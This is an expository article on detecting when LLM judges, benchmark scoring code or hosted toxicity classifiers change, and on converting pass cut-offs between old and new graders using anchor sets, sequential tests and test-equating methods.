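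In these trials, the rule the researchers fixed beforehand included the full test's triggers for separation and differing decisions but left out rank agreement. On the larger pool, rank agreement was 0.66 between the GPT versions and 0.82 between repeated gradings by GPT-5.5. On the anchors, agreement between versions was also below both retest figures. Under the full test, the recommendation would therefore have been to rescore everything. The results support a simpler two-question rule rather than the three-question sequence.

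The small anchor set also limits the test. For the GPT pair, 12.5% means 6 decisions out of 48, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been on the other side of the 10% trigger. The researchers found that about 24 well-chosen anchors are enough to recognise a grader that works normally, but they recommend a larger check when a result is near a trigger. It also helps to look at ties as well as separation. The Mistral judge's separation of 0.24 was so close to the limit that only 51% of random resamples of the anchors triggered the alarm, but its share of identical scores clearly showed a problem.

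A test like this requires knowing when the grader was replaced and having access to both versions. It won't catch a change that a provider makes without notice, so detecting one calls for the continuous monitoring that *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes.

### A better model is not always a better grader

Zhang and Yang mostly asked how scores and rankings moved. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* whether upgrades make judges more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of a model from the company MiniMax. On three of their four datasets, a judge chose which of two responses was better, and the researchers checked its choice against the dataset's label.

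Of 18 steps from one model to the next, only two showed a significant gain after correcting for the number of tests, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine MiniMax steps made a significant difference. On one dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest, at 76.9% compared with 77.9%.

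Replacing a judge can change the verdicts even when accuracy stays the same. Two judges that are each right on 85% of pairs can disagree on as many as 30%, if they make their mistakes on different pairs. A team that requires a new system to win 55% of comparisons against the old one could therefore get opposite results from two equally accurate judges.

Upgrades reduced some biases. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32% of cases and the MiniMax models in 12% to 15%. A team that always puts its new system first may therefore see that system's win rate change after an upgrade only because the judge's preference for one position has weakened. Randomising the order avoids most of this problem.

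Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helped very little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time on LLMBar with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. A team that replaces its judge therefore cannot rely on more votes from the new judge to cancel out the effects of the change.

A new grader can change the order of individual items and still rank whole systems the same way. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) compared graders on two coding benchmarks at Meta. A grader based on Claude ranked the coding agents in the same order as one based on GPT-5.5 but scored them about 11.5 points higher. Each agent's result was an average over at least 105 tasks, so differences on single tasks could cancel out. The team might only have to move the cut-off in a rule about such averages, but a rule about single outputs could need much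 more work. Even an upgrade within one model family can shift scores substantially, by up to 13% of the scale for essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026).

### Scoring code shifts too

Scoring code gives the same result each time it runs on the same data, but developers revise it too. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, studied this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from simulated customers. The benchmark's developers provide a command for regrading saved conversations under newer rules. Liu graded the same conversations under several versions of the rules without running an agent or calling a language model, so only the grading could change the results.

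One release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The new criteria reversed 77 of 800 results when applied to older conversations, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Individual models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 percentage points, and two models swapped places. The code that applied the criteria did not cause these reversals. In Zhang and Yang's terms, this resembles a change in the weights, since no single adjustment to a cut-off could undo it.

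Developers often have good reasons for such revisions. According to the *Benchmark* page on HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in the earlier τ-bench have known problems, including incorrect answers and contradictory rules. If a team set its cut-off using scores affected by these errors, correcting them changes what the cut-off requires.

A later τ²-bench release corrected the code itself for banking tasks. In the conversations Liu regraded, no result went from pass to fail, but some systems gained more than others. Across 17 submissions, 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings reversed, and one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The benchmark's developers had warned users that scores from before and after the release were not comparable, a warning they had not given for the airline tasks.

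The grading command failed on telecom tasks because it misidentified the agent type in four files and rebuilt the test environment without the tools that the simulated customer had used. Scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, but the command still printed a normal-looking score for each file. A team with an automatic release rule would have rejected all four systems.

Grading new runs under a revised benchmark makes it harder to tell why scores changed. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in its test of agents that work in a computer terminal. One combination of agent and model improved by 12.1%, but the corrections changed instructions and computing limits as well as tests, so part of the improvement may come from tasks that became possible to finish rather than from a more generous grader.

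Even unchanged grading code can treat two systems differently. On HAL's airline test, the code graded a conversation only if it ended in a particular way and recorded all others as failures. An agent built for the benchmark nearly always ended its conversations that way, while a general-purpose agent did so only about half the time. On tasks involving the airline's database, the general agent trailed by 13 percentage points. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations by the benchmark's own rule, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem and now describe the general agent's published scores as a lower bound.

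## Telling a changed grader from a changed system

Suppose a company has an LLM judge score its customer support assistant every week on a scale from 0 to 100. The average has stayed near 78 for months, and the company requires at least 75. One week it falls to 74. The assistant may have got worse, perhaps because of a faulty update. Customers may have started asking harder questions. Or the judge may have changed and now gives lower scores to the same answers. Each cause calls for a different response, but the weekly average alone can't show which one is at work:

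average score = average of G(S(x)) over the inputs x

Here S is the system, which turns an input x into an output, and G is the grader. A change in S, G or the mix of inputs can move the average score by the same amount.

### Re-scoring fixed outputs

To check whether the judge has changed, the company keeps an anchor set, which is a saved collection of past answers with their scores, and later has the current judge score them again. The answers are fixed, so changes in the assistant or the customers can't affect the new scores. Any shift beyond the judge's usual variation between runs therefore comes from the judge.

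Suppose the anchors averaged 77.0 when the company saved them and average 74.5 now. If the judge has shifted equally on new answers, it accounts for 2.5 of the 4 points lost. The other 1.5 points may come from the assistant or the questions, and further comparisons can separate these:

| Hold fixed | Compare | A difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Old and new scores | The grader |
| Inputs and grader | Outputs of the old and new systems | The system |
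| System and grader | Old and new inputs | The inputs |

This reasoning requires the anchor outputs to stay frozen, along with everything else the grader reads, such as the customer's question or a reference translation. The anchors must also resemble current outputs, because the grader's scores may have shifted by a different amount on other kinds of text. The grader's developers must not have used the anchors either. A new version trained on those answers and their human ratings could match the ratings on the anchors but not on other outputs, so public datasets are a risky source of anchors.

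A team can detect a shift without human ratings, but it needs them to find out whether the new scores are closer to the standard than the old ones.

### Graders that change behind the same name

A team that runs its own copy of a grader knows when that copy changes, but a provider that hosts a grader on its own servers can change the model without changing its name. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017. It scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without providing version numbers or a list of changes.

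Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The text had not changed since its publication in 2020, so it worked as a very large anchor set:

| | Published in 2020 | Scored again in February 2023 |
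|---|---|---|
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 ("toxic") | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% (the paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts). Lowering the cut-off would not have undone the change, because 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic. Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a prompt containing an obvious swear word rose from 0.11 to 0.89.

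The retraining also affected HELM, a public benchmark that had tested 37 language models. Each model's toxicity results dated from when it was added to HELM, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of the grader. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same outputs again. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Under a 10% limit, the same outputs would have failed before the rescoring and passed afterwards.

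The researchers recommended that maintainers of such benchmarks keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores have changed, they should rescore all earlier models too.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and won't provide direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed reference for historical comparisons. A company that has set its own threshold on Perspective scores should score its own anchors before the shutdown, because it won't be able to get Perspective scores for them afterwards.

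A similar problem can arise with OpenAI's moderation service for harmful content. The current documentation, *Moderation*, warns that OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so policies that rely on the category scores "may need recalibration over time". Customers request the model as "omni-moderation-latest", and the reply in the documentation's example contains only that same name, so it doesn't reveal an upgrade. Customers can use the service's yes-or-no flag instead of setting their own cut-off, but then OpenAI chooses the cut-off.

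A model name that appears to fix the version does not guarantee that the model stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, for over four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first pieces of its reply, then compared the averages from successive days. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting openly available models, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, although one told them that it makes changes regularly.

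This method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but it can't show whether a change affects grades. New hardware can also trigger it, and it can miss a change that leaves the start of a reply the same. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. The method is best used as a cheap signal that the anchors need scoring again, much like the fixed test prompts that *LLM Judges as Raters* used to monitor its hosted judges.

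### How many anchors a team needs

Each anchor has an old score and a new one, so a team can work with the differences between them. If SD is the standard deviation of these differences and n is the number of anchors, the average difference has a standard error of SD ÷ √n. The number of anchors then follows from two choices, how often the team accepts a false alarm and how often it wants to catch a real shift:

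1. At the 5% level, the team reports a change if the average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. A true shift of exactly 1.96 standard errors would cross this line only half the time. For an 80% chance (80% power), the shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger.
3. The shift must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × SD ÷ √n.

Solving for n gives:

n ≈ (2.8 × SD ÷ shift)²

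With a standard deviation of 10 and a shift of 3, the result is 87.1, so the team needs 88 anchors. A shift of 3 points is what matters to the company in the example, because its assistant normally scores 3 points above the cut-off. Smaller shifts quickly become expensive to detect:

| Shift to detect, if SD is 10 | Anchors needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 32 |
| 3 points | 88 |
| 2 points | 196 |
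| 1 point | 784 |

Scoring the same answers twice requires far fewer answers than comparing two separate random samples. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 20, because some answers are much better than others, and the differences between each answer's two scores have a standard deviation of 10. With separate samples, the team would need about 697 answers in each to detect a shift of 3 points.

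A team can get a first estimate of SD by having the current judge score the anchors twice. That estimate will probably be too low, because a new version may also disagree with the old one about individual answers. The calculation covers only the average, whereas the one-off test by Zhang and Yang also checks order and resolution.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The 5% level applies to one test at a planned time, but a team with a hosted judge may want to test every day. If the judge never changes and each day's test uses fresh, independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is:

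1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Pooling each day's results with the earlier ones before testing reduces the problem, because successive tests share most of their data. But the average still varies by chance, and a team that stops at the first significant result has many opportunities to stop on a false alarm. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), running 100 such tests on data with no real effect produced a false alarm 37.6% of the time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that the probability can reach 100% with unlimited data.

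A rule against looking early is hard to enforce, so *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes tests that stay valid however often people look. Some of these tests work like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new result that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and the bets gain nothing on average. The chance that the money ever reaches B units is then at most 1/B, by Ville's inequality. If the team raises an alarm only at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%.

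In the simulation with 100 looks, tests of this type gave false alarms about 2% of the time. But they usually need more data to detect a real change than a single planned test does.

### Assigning blame to the judge or the system

*Who Drifted*, published in June 2026, combines such a betting test with an anchor set. The method assumes that a cheap judge scores every live output and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a sample. It works as follows:

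1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside anchors with human ratings, which never change. The strong judge scores them all, and the average gap between judge and humans becomes the baseline.
2. During operation, the software regularly draws an anchor at random, for example after every fifth live item, and has the current strong judge score it again.
3. One set of betting tests checks whether the gap on the anchors has moved from the baseline.
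4. Another set checks whether the quality of live outputs has fallen, separately for each topic and criterion.
5. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and assigns the blame.

With judge scores and human ratings both on a scale from 0 to 1, the method converts each gap to a number g:

g = (judge's score − human rating + 1) ÷ 2

If q is the baseline value of g, a bet that the judge has become more lenient multiplies the money by 1 + λ(g − q), and a bet that it has become stricter multiplies it by 1 + λ(q − g). The stake λ may depend only on earlier results, which keeps the odds fair.

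If the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.2 higher, so that g is always 0.1 above the baseline, a bet on leniency with λ = 1 grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 units after 49 anchors. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, so the bet's value also falls at times. Five criteria and two directions require ten bets at once, and setting the alarm at 100 units keeps their combined chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

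A stricter judge lowers both the live scores and the anchor scores, so the system alarm may go off before the anchor alarm even though the system hasn't changed. The team therefore waits for a guard window of W items after a system alarm before deciding what changed. If an anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or within the window, the team attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system.

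The paper tests the method on ratings of assistant responses (HelpSteer2) and of summaries (TL;DR). Each run has 1,200 live items, with a change after the first 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and was slightly more lenient on most criteria. In another, the judge received a stricter prompt. With 200 anchors, one after every fifth item, and a guard window of 300, the results were:

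| Change in the judge | Dataset | Blamed on the judge | Blamed on the system | Median delay, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient model | HelpSteer2 | 60 of 60 runs | 0 | 498 |
| More lenient model | TL;DR | 50 of 60 runs | 0 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 110 of 120 runs | 10 | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 120 of 120 runs | 0 | 205 |

The lenient model was an easy test, so its zeros are weak evidence. The live monitor responds only to falling scores, and a judge that raises them is unlikely to cause a false system alarm. The stricter prompt was a harder test, and shortening the guard window from 300 items to 50 raised the number of HelpSteer2 runs blamed on the system from 10 to 29.

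In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the system had also got worse. The paper counts a verdict against the judge as correct in these runs, because a changed judge makes the system alarm untrustworthy. A team that stops investigating after that verdict would miss a real fault, so it should also check the system with a judge it trusts.

When only the system got worse, the method flagged the system in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It wrongly flagged the judge in two runs on each dataset, and in two of 60 runs where nothing had changed. An ordinary test repeated after every anchor raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged runs on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR.

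Too few anchors can make the method blame the system for a change in the judge, which is worse than a slow alarm. In tests where the only change was an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, the method used 50 anchors, one after every 20th item, and a guard window of 50. It wrongly blamed the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors, one after every fifth item, it did so in 0 and 5 runs, respectively. The larger set-up costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live item, and the anchors account for less than a third of its cost.

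The evidence comes from streams assembled from existing datasets, not from a live product, and the experimenter deliberately changed the judge. The anchors also came from public data, so a judge's developers could have trained on the anchors' human ratings. The results are better evidence for the method's logic than for its error rates elsewhere.

### Changes that anchors miss

An anchor set can reveal changes only on the kinds of output it contains. A team whose anchors were all code, for instance, would have missed the new Mistral judge's failure on research proposals.

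If the affected kind of output is rare among the anchors, averaging dilutes the change. Suppose a judge becomes 12 points stricter on legal questions, which make up a tenth of the anchors. The overall average moves by only 1.2 points, and if the standard deviation is 10, detecting that shift takes 545 anchors by the formula. *Who Drifted* pools its anchors across topics and acknowledges that this makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect. Testing six topics separately for a 3-point shift would take 88 anchors each, or 528 in total, and somewhat more to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Adding anchors on these topics would not help detect a change on a topic missing from the set.

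New kinds of output can also mislead a team when the grader hasn't changed. A new system may write much longer answers, or its developers may have tuned it on the grader's scores. If the grader overrates such answers, the live average rises while the anchors' scores stay the same. The anchors correctly indicate that the grader hasn't changed, but the team may wrongly conclude that the system has improved.

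Teams can reduce this risk by regularly adding recent outputs to the anchor set and having people rate them. They should keep some old anchors, since replacing the whole set at once would break the comparison with earlier scores. A team can compare the current judge's score for a new anchor with the human rating to check whether the judge is wrong about that kind of output, but it can't tell how the judge would have scored that anchor last year unless it can still run the old version.

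## Carrying a cut-off from an old scale to a new one

A team that has found a shift in its anchors' scores still needs to find the new score that matches its old cut-off. Organisations that run school and admissions tests have long had the same problem. They write new questions for each test date so that nobody can learn the answers in advance, and some sets of questions are easier than others. A 29 on an easy version may reflect no more knowledge than a 28 on a harder one. Equating means finding which score on one version, or form, corresponds to a given score on another.

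In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, Moses (2025) traces the practice to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test that the US military used to select recruits in the First World War. Its developers assigned questions to forms at random, kept only those forms that proved about equally difficult, and treated the raw scores as interchangeable. In the early 1920s, researchers proposed formulas that testing organisations still use for forms that differ in difficulty.

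Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, considers a simpler alternative, rescaling the scores from each test date so that the average is always 50. People could then get a higher score by choosing a date when weaker candidates take the test, and nobody could tell whether average achievement had changed. An AI team would make a similar mistake if it reset its cut-off after every grader update so that 90% of its current system's outputs passed, because the pass rate would be 90% even if the system had got worse since the last update.

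### Finding something in common

To separate a change in the test from a change in the people taking it, testers need something that both forms share. Kolen describes three designs. In the first, the same people take both forms, half of them in reverse order to balance out fatigue and practice. In the second, testers assign the two forms at random to comparable groups. In the third, different groups take different forms, but both forms contain some of the same questions, called common items.

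For graders, the outputs correspond to the test takers, and the two graders correspond to the two forms. Scoring one anchor set with both graders therefore follows the first design. Fatigue and practice don't affect a judge that scores each output in a separate call.

Common items are useful when the two groups differ. In Kolen's example, group A averages 72 out of 100 on the first form and group B averages 77 on the second. On 20 common items, group A gets 65% right and group B gets 75%. Group B leads by 10 percentage points on the common items but by only 5 on the full test, so the second form is probably harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification, and the actual methods rest on strong statistical assumptions. An AI team that has lost its old outputs could try something similar with human ratings, if people rated samples from both periods by the same rubric.

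The common items should be a miniature version of the whole test. Suppose one group gets 70% of one type of question right and 80% of another, while a second group does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both types, each group averages 75%. If three-quarters of the common items are of the first type, the groups average 72.5% and 77.5% on those items and appear to differ by 5 points. Similarly, an anchor set with too many legal questions would overweight the new grader's severity on legal answers.

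### Three ways to convert a cut-off

Suppose a team has a cut-off of 75 and scores its anchors with both graders. The old scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The new ones have a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 8.

Mean equating treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of points from their averages:

new = old − 70 + 64

The cut-off of 75 becomes 69. This method assumes that the new grader is stricter by 6 points everywhere on the scale.

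Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations from their averages:

new = 64 + (8 / 10) × (old − 70)

An old score of 75 is half a standard deviation above the mean. Half a standard deviation on the new scale is 4 points, so the new cut-off is 68.

Equipercentile equating treats two scores as equivalent if the same share of anchors falls at or below each of them:

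e(x) = G⁻¹[F(x)]

Here F(x) is the share of anchors that score x or less on the old scale, and G⁻¹ gives the new score with the same share at or below it. For a single cut-off, this keeps the share of anchors that pass the same. If 31 of 100 anchors reached 75 under the old grader, the new cut-off is the 31st-highest score under the new one. That score is about 68 if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, but it may be closer to 69 if the new scores have a long tail at the low end.

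The methods often agree. Mean and linear equating give the same result when the standard deviations are equal, and linear and equipercentile equating give the same result when the two distributions have the same shape. The choice of method matters most for cut-offs far from the average. For example, an old cut-off of 90 becomes 84 by mean equating and 80 by linear equating.

### Why regression moves the standard

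Someone with a general training in statistics might instead fit a regression line that predicts the new score from the old one:

new = 64 + r × (8 / 10) × (old − 70)

The only addition to the linear formula is r, the correlation between the two sets of scores. If r is 0.8, the cut-off of 75 becomes 67.2.

A regression line gives the average new score of outputs that the old grader scored at 75. Some of these outputs got 75 partly because the old grader happened to overrate them. The new grader won't usually make the same mistakes, so its scores for these outputs lie closer to the mean. This is the right estimate for someone who wants to predict a missing score, but as a cut-off it lowers the standard:

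| Old cut-off | Mean equating | Linear equating | Regression | Pass share before | Pass share after regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 48 | 51.2 | 98% | 95% |
| 70 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 50% | 50% |
| 75 | 69 | 68 | 67.2 | 31% | 34% |
| 90 | 84 | 80 | 76.8 | 2% | 5% |

Regression pulls a cut-off towards the average, which makes demanding cut-offs easier to pass and easy ones harder. The effect builds up with repeated use. If scores follow a bell curve and a team replaces its grader three times, using regression each time with a correlation of 0.8, the pass share for the same outputs rises from 31% to 40%.

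Moses lists symmetry among the requirements for equating, meaning that converting a score to the new scale and back must return the original score. Linear equating turns 75 into 68 and 68 back into 75. Regression turns 75 into 67.2, but converting back requires a second line, which predicts the old score from the new one and turns 67.2 into 73.2. That line predicts an old score of 75 at a new score of 69, so the same anchors support a cut-off of 67.2 or 69, depending on which grader's scores the team predicts. A cut-off of 67.2 passes 34% of outputs, and a cut-off of 69 passes 27%.

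Equating preserves the pass share but not every individual decision. In this example, about 18% of outputs change sides at the new cut-off of 68, half of them newly passing and half newly failing. A cut-off of 69 would reverse slightly fewer decisions, but only by failing more outputs overall. If r were 1, no decisions would change, and regression and linear equating would give the same cut-off.

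### How many anchors a conversion needs

A converted cut-off is an estimate, so it has a margin of error. With 100 anchors and bell-shaped scores, the linear result of 68 has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the correct cut-off could easily be 67 or 69. The equipercentile result has a standard error of about 1.0, because it depends mostly on the few anchors near the cut-off, and it would need nearly three times as many anchors to be as precise as the linear result. Testing organisations reduce this error by smoothing, or fitting a smooth curve to the score distribution before reading off the percentiles.

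Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 methods on data from 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two overlapping forms, drew groups of 50 to 2,000 candidates for each form, and compared each method's conversion with one based on all the exam's candidates, who numbered at least 5,000. Many methods performed about equally well. But at least one other method consistently beat equipercentile equating without smoothing, and at least one consistently beat leaving the scores unadjusted.

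With 100 candidates or fewer per form, one of the best methods was odds-transform equating, which Benton and Carroll developed themselves. It uses a single increasing formula that maps zero to zero, the maximum to the maximum and the mean to the mean. Fixing the ends of the scale makes up for a lack of data there, but doing so is riskier with LLM judges because a severe new judge may never award the top score.

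Most of the study concerns groups of different ability. When the same people take both forms, Benton and Carroll consider the problem largely solved, except for estimating the percentiles well. A team with saved anchors is in this easier case. Linear equating seems a sensible default with about 100 anchors. Smoothed equipercentile equating becomes attractive with several hundred, especially if the two score distributions have clearly different shapes.

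Kolen warns that errors add up over repeated conversions. If each conversion has an independent standard error of 0.6, four in a row have a combined standard error of 1.2. A team can avoid this by equating every new grader directly with the original one, using the original anchor scores.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The largest test of these ideas on LLM judges is a study of essay grading, which Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, published in August 2026. *LLM Judges as Raters* audits 12 judges from four providers. Sunkavalli fixed his main hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting the data. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays by American students. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through because its provider had classed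 it as a legacy model. Each judge scored every essay at least three times.

ENEM essays get up to 200 points on each of five criteria, for a maximum of 1,000. The most lenient judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, gave scores that averaged 30 points above the human reference scores. The most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The judges' average scores therefore spanned 219 points on the same essays, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

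On the English essays, the most lenient and most severe of the 11 judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay task. The average scores of the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since the extremes of a group of 11 will usually be further apart than the scores of two raters. After adjusting for the different numbers of judges and raters, Sunkavalli found that severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among judges as among trained raters.

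The audit also covered five changes from one model to a newer one:

| Change of judge | Shift in the average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 45 points more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 133 points stricter |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 19 points stricter |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 125 points more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | 71 points stricter |

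All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they followed no pattern that a team could use to predict the next one. Even two successive versions of Sonnet moved in opposite directions. Agreement with human scores, by a measure that is partly sensitive to severity, clearly changed in four of the five cases. This contradicted Sunkavalli's hypothesis that updates would change severity but not agreement, so that the usual checks would miss them.

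### What the anchors recovered

After the preregistered tests, Sunkavalli tried several remedies. This part of the audit was exploratory, so its results are less certain. He used some of the human-scored ENEM essays as anchors to correct each judge's scores, then checked the corrected scores on 400 other essays. He repeated this with 200 random splits.

The correction worked well for averages. Without it, a team that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen a decline of 133 points in essays that hadn't changed. With 100 anchors for each version, the apparent decline shrank to 0.1 points on average. The error for a single team would usually be larger, but it would be within 13 points in 95% of cases.

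Individual decisions improved less. At a cut-off of 600 points, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Adding a constant to its scores, based on 100 anchors, had the following effect:

| Correction of Nova Lite's scores | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Constant added | 10% | 16% | 26% |
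| Linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile equating | 14% | 14% | 28% |

More than a quarter of the essays still ended up on the wrong side of the cut-off. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions about essays without human help, even after such a correction.

Sunkavalli also measured the root mean square error, which is the typical size of the error on a single essay. Averaged over all judges, it fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 10. Linear equating reduced the error to 154, but equipercentile equating left it at 178. He attributes this to overfitting, in which the conversion follows accidental features of the anchors.

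Overfitting may not be the main reason. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation with them is about 0.515. If a conversion gives the judge's scores the same mean and spread as the human scores, the error should be:

180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) ≈ 177

This is almost exactly the reported error for equipercentile equating, without any overfitting. Linear equating, as defined above, matches the mean and spread too, so it should have produced about the same error. The reported 154 is instead what a regression would give:

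180 × √(1 − 0.515²) ≈ 154

The method that Sunkavalli calls linear equating may therefore have been a regression. Regression always does best on this measure because it minimizes squared error, but that doesn't make it better for placing a cut-off. In the table above, equipercentile equating wrongly failed as many essays as it wrongly passed, so it kept the pass share at the human level. The other two corrections made the pass share 6 percentage points too high.

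### A monitor with 20 essays

Sunkavalli also tested how few anchor essays a team needs to detect a version change with a paired t-test on the two versions' scores. With 20 essays, the test had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change in four of the five cases. When nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time.

Twenty essays were enough for four of the shifts because those shifts were large, from 45 to 133 points. The fifth shift, 19 points between Opus versions, took about 100 essays to detect with near certainty. These figures fit the earlier formula for the number of anchors. The differences on single essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points. With a standard deviation of 47, the formula gives 48 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting a 19-point shift.

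Monitoring agreement with human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the 133-point Sonnet shift only 77% of the time. A team also can't use a fall in agreement to move the cut-off, because it doesn't show whether the new judge is stricter or more lenient.

### How far the audit's results carry

All the judges ran on Amazon Bedrock, and the software that serves a model may partly cause a shift. The judges had to reply in at most 100 tokens (short pieces of text), so they couldn't reason at length before choosing a score.

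The human reference scores are also imperfect. The ENEM scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and each essay has only one set of scores, with no information about who gave them. Some of the 26% of essays that remained misclassified may have had the wrong human score. The claim that most judges are stricter than people depends on these human scores, but the comparison between judges doesn't, since they all scored the same essays.

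Severity also depended on the task. When the judges gave ENEM essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the English instructions changed which judges were strictest, but rewording the Portuguese ones hardly did. A conversion therefore holds only for the prompt and rubric used to score the anchors.

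### Precedents in essay scoring and medicine

Testing organisations used software to grade essays long before LLM judges existed, and they have had to upgrade it. Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the US has used a program called e-rater since 1999. Its second major version measured different features of an essay and combined them in a new way. Attali and Burstein (2005), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater v.2.0*, compared its performance with the previous version's and presented evidence on its validity and reliability. Such a comparison shows whether the new version grades well, but a testing organisation still has to work out separately which new score corresponds to an old cut-off.

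Human scoring can provide a regular check even without an upgrade. West Virginia's education department (WVDE, 2018) describes an annual study in which teachers and other educators from across the state receive training and score randomly selected essays by hand. The department then compares their scores with the computer's. One study had 43 participants.

ETS has also considered using the software as the fixed point. In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) evaluated e-rater as a way to keep scores stable over time. This requires a version that doesn't change, but ETS describes e-rater as continually being developed and improved. An organisation that wants both a stable trend and improved grading would have to keep a frozen copy for the trend and grade with the latest version.

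The cut-off for the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test is a clearer case of one that had to move. The test measures the concentration of a protein in the blood, and a high result can lead to a biopsy for prostate cancer. *Interassay Variability and Clinical Implications of Five Different Prostate-specific Antigen Assays* traces the usual cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre to a 1986 study by Hybritech, the first manufacturer of the test. The World Health Organization (WHO) later issued a reference material for PSA, and tests calibrated to it give results about 20% lower for the same blood.

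Beckman Coulter's *Access Hybritech PSA* (2008), the product information for one such test, therefore pairs the cut-off of 4.0 on the Hybritech calibration with 3.1 on the WHO calibration. A reduction of exactly 20% would give 3.2, but the company chose 3.1 to match the clinical performance of the original test. The document also includes a table for converting results between the two calibrations.

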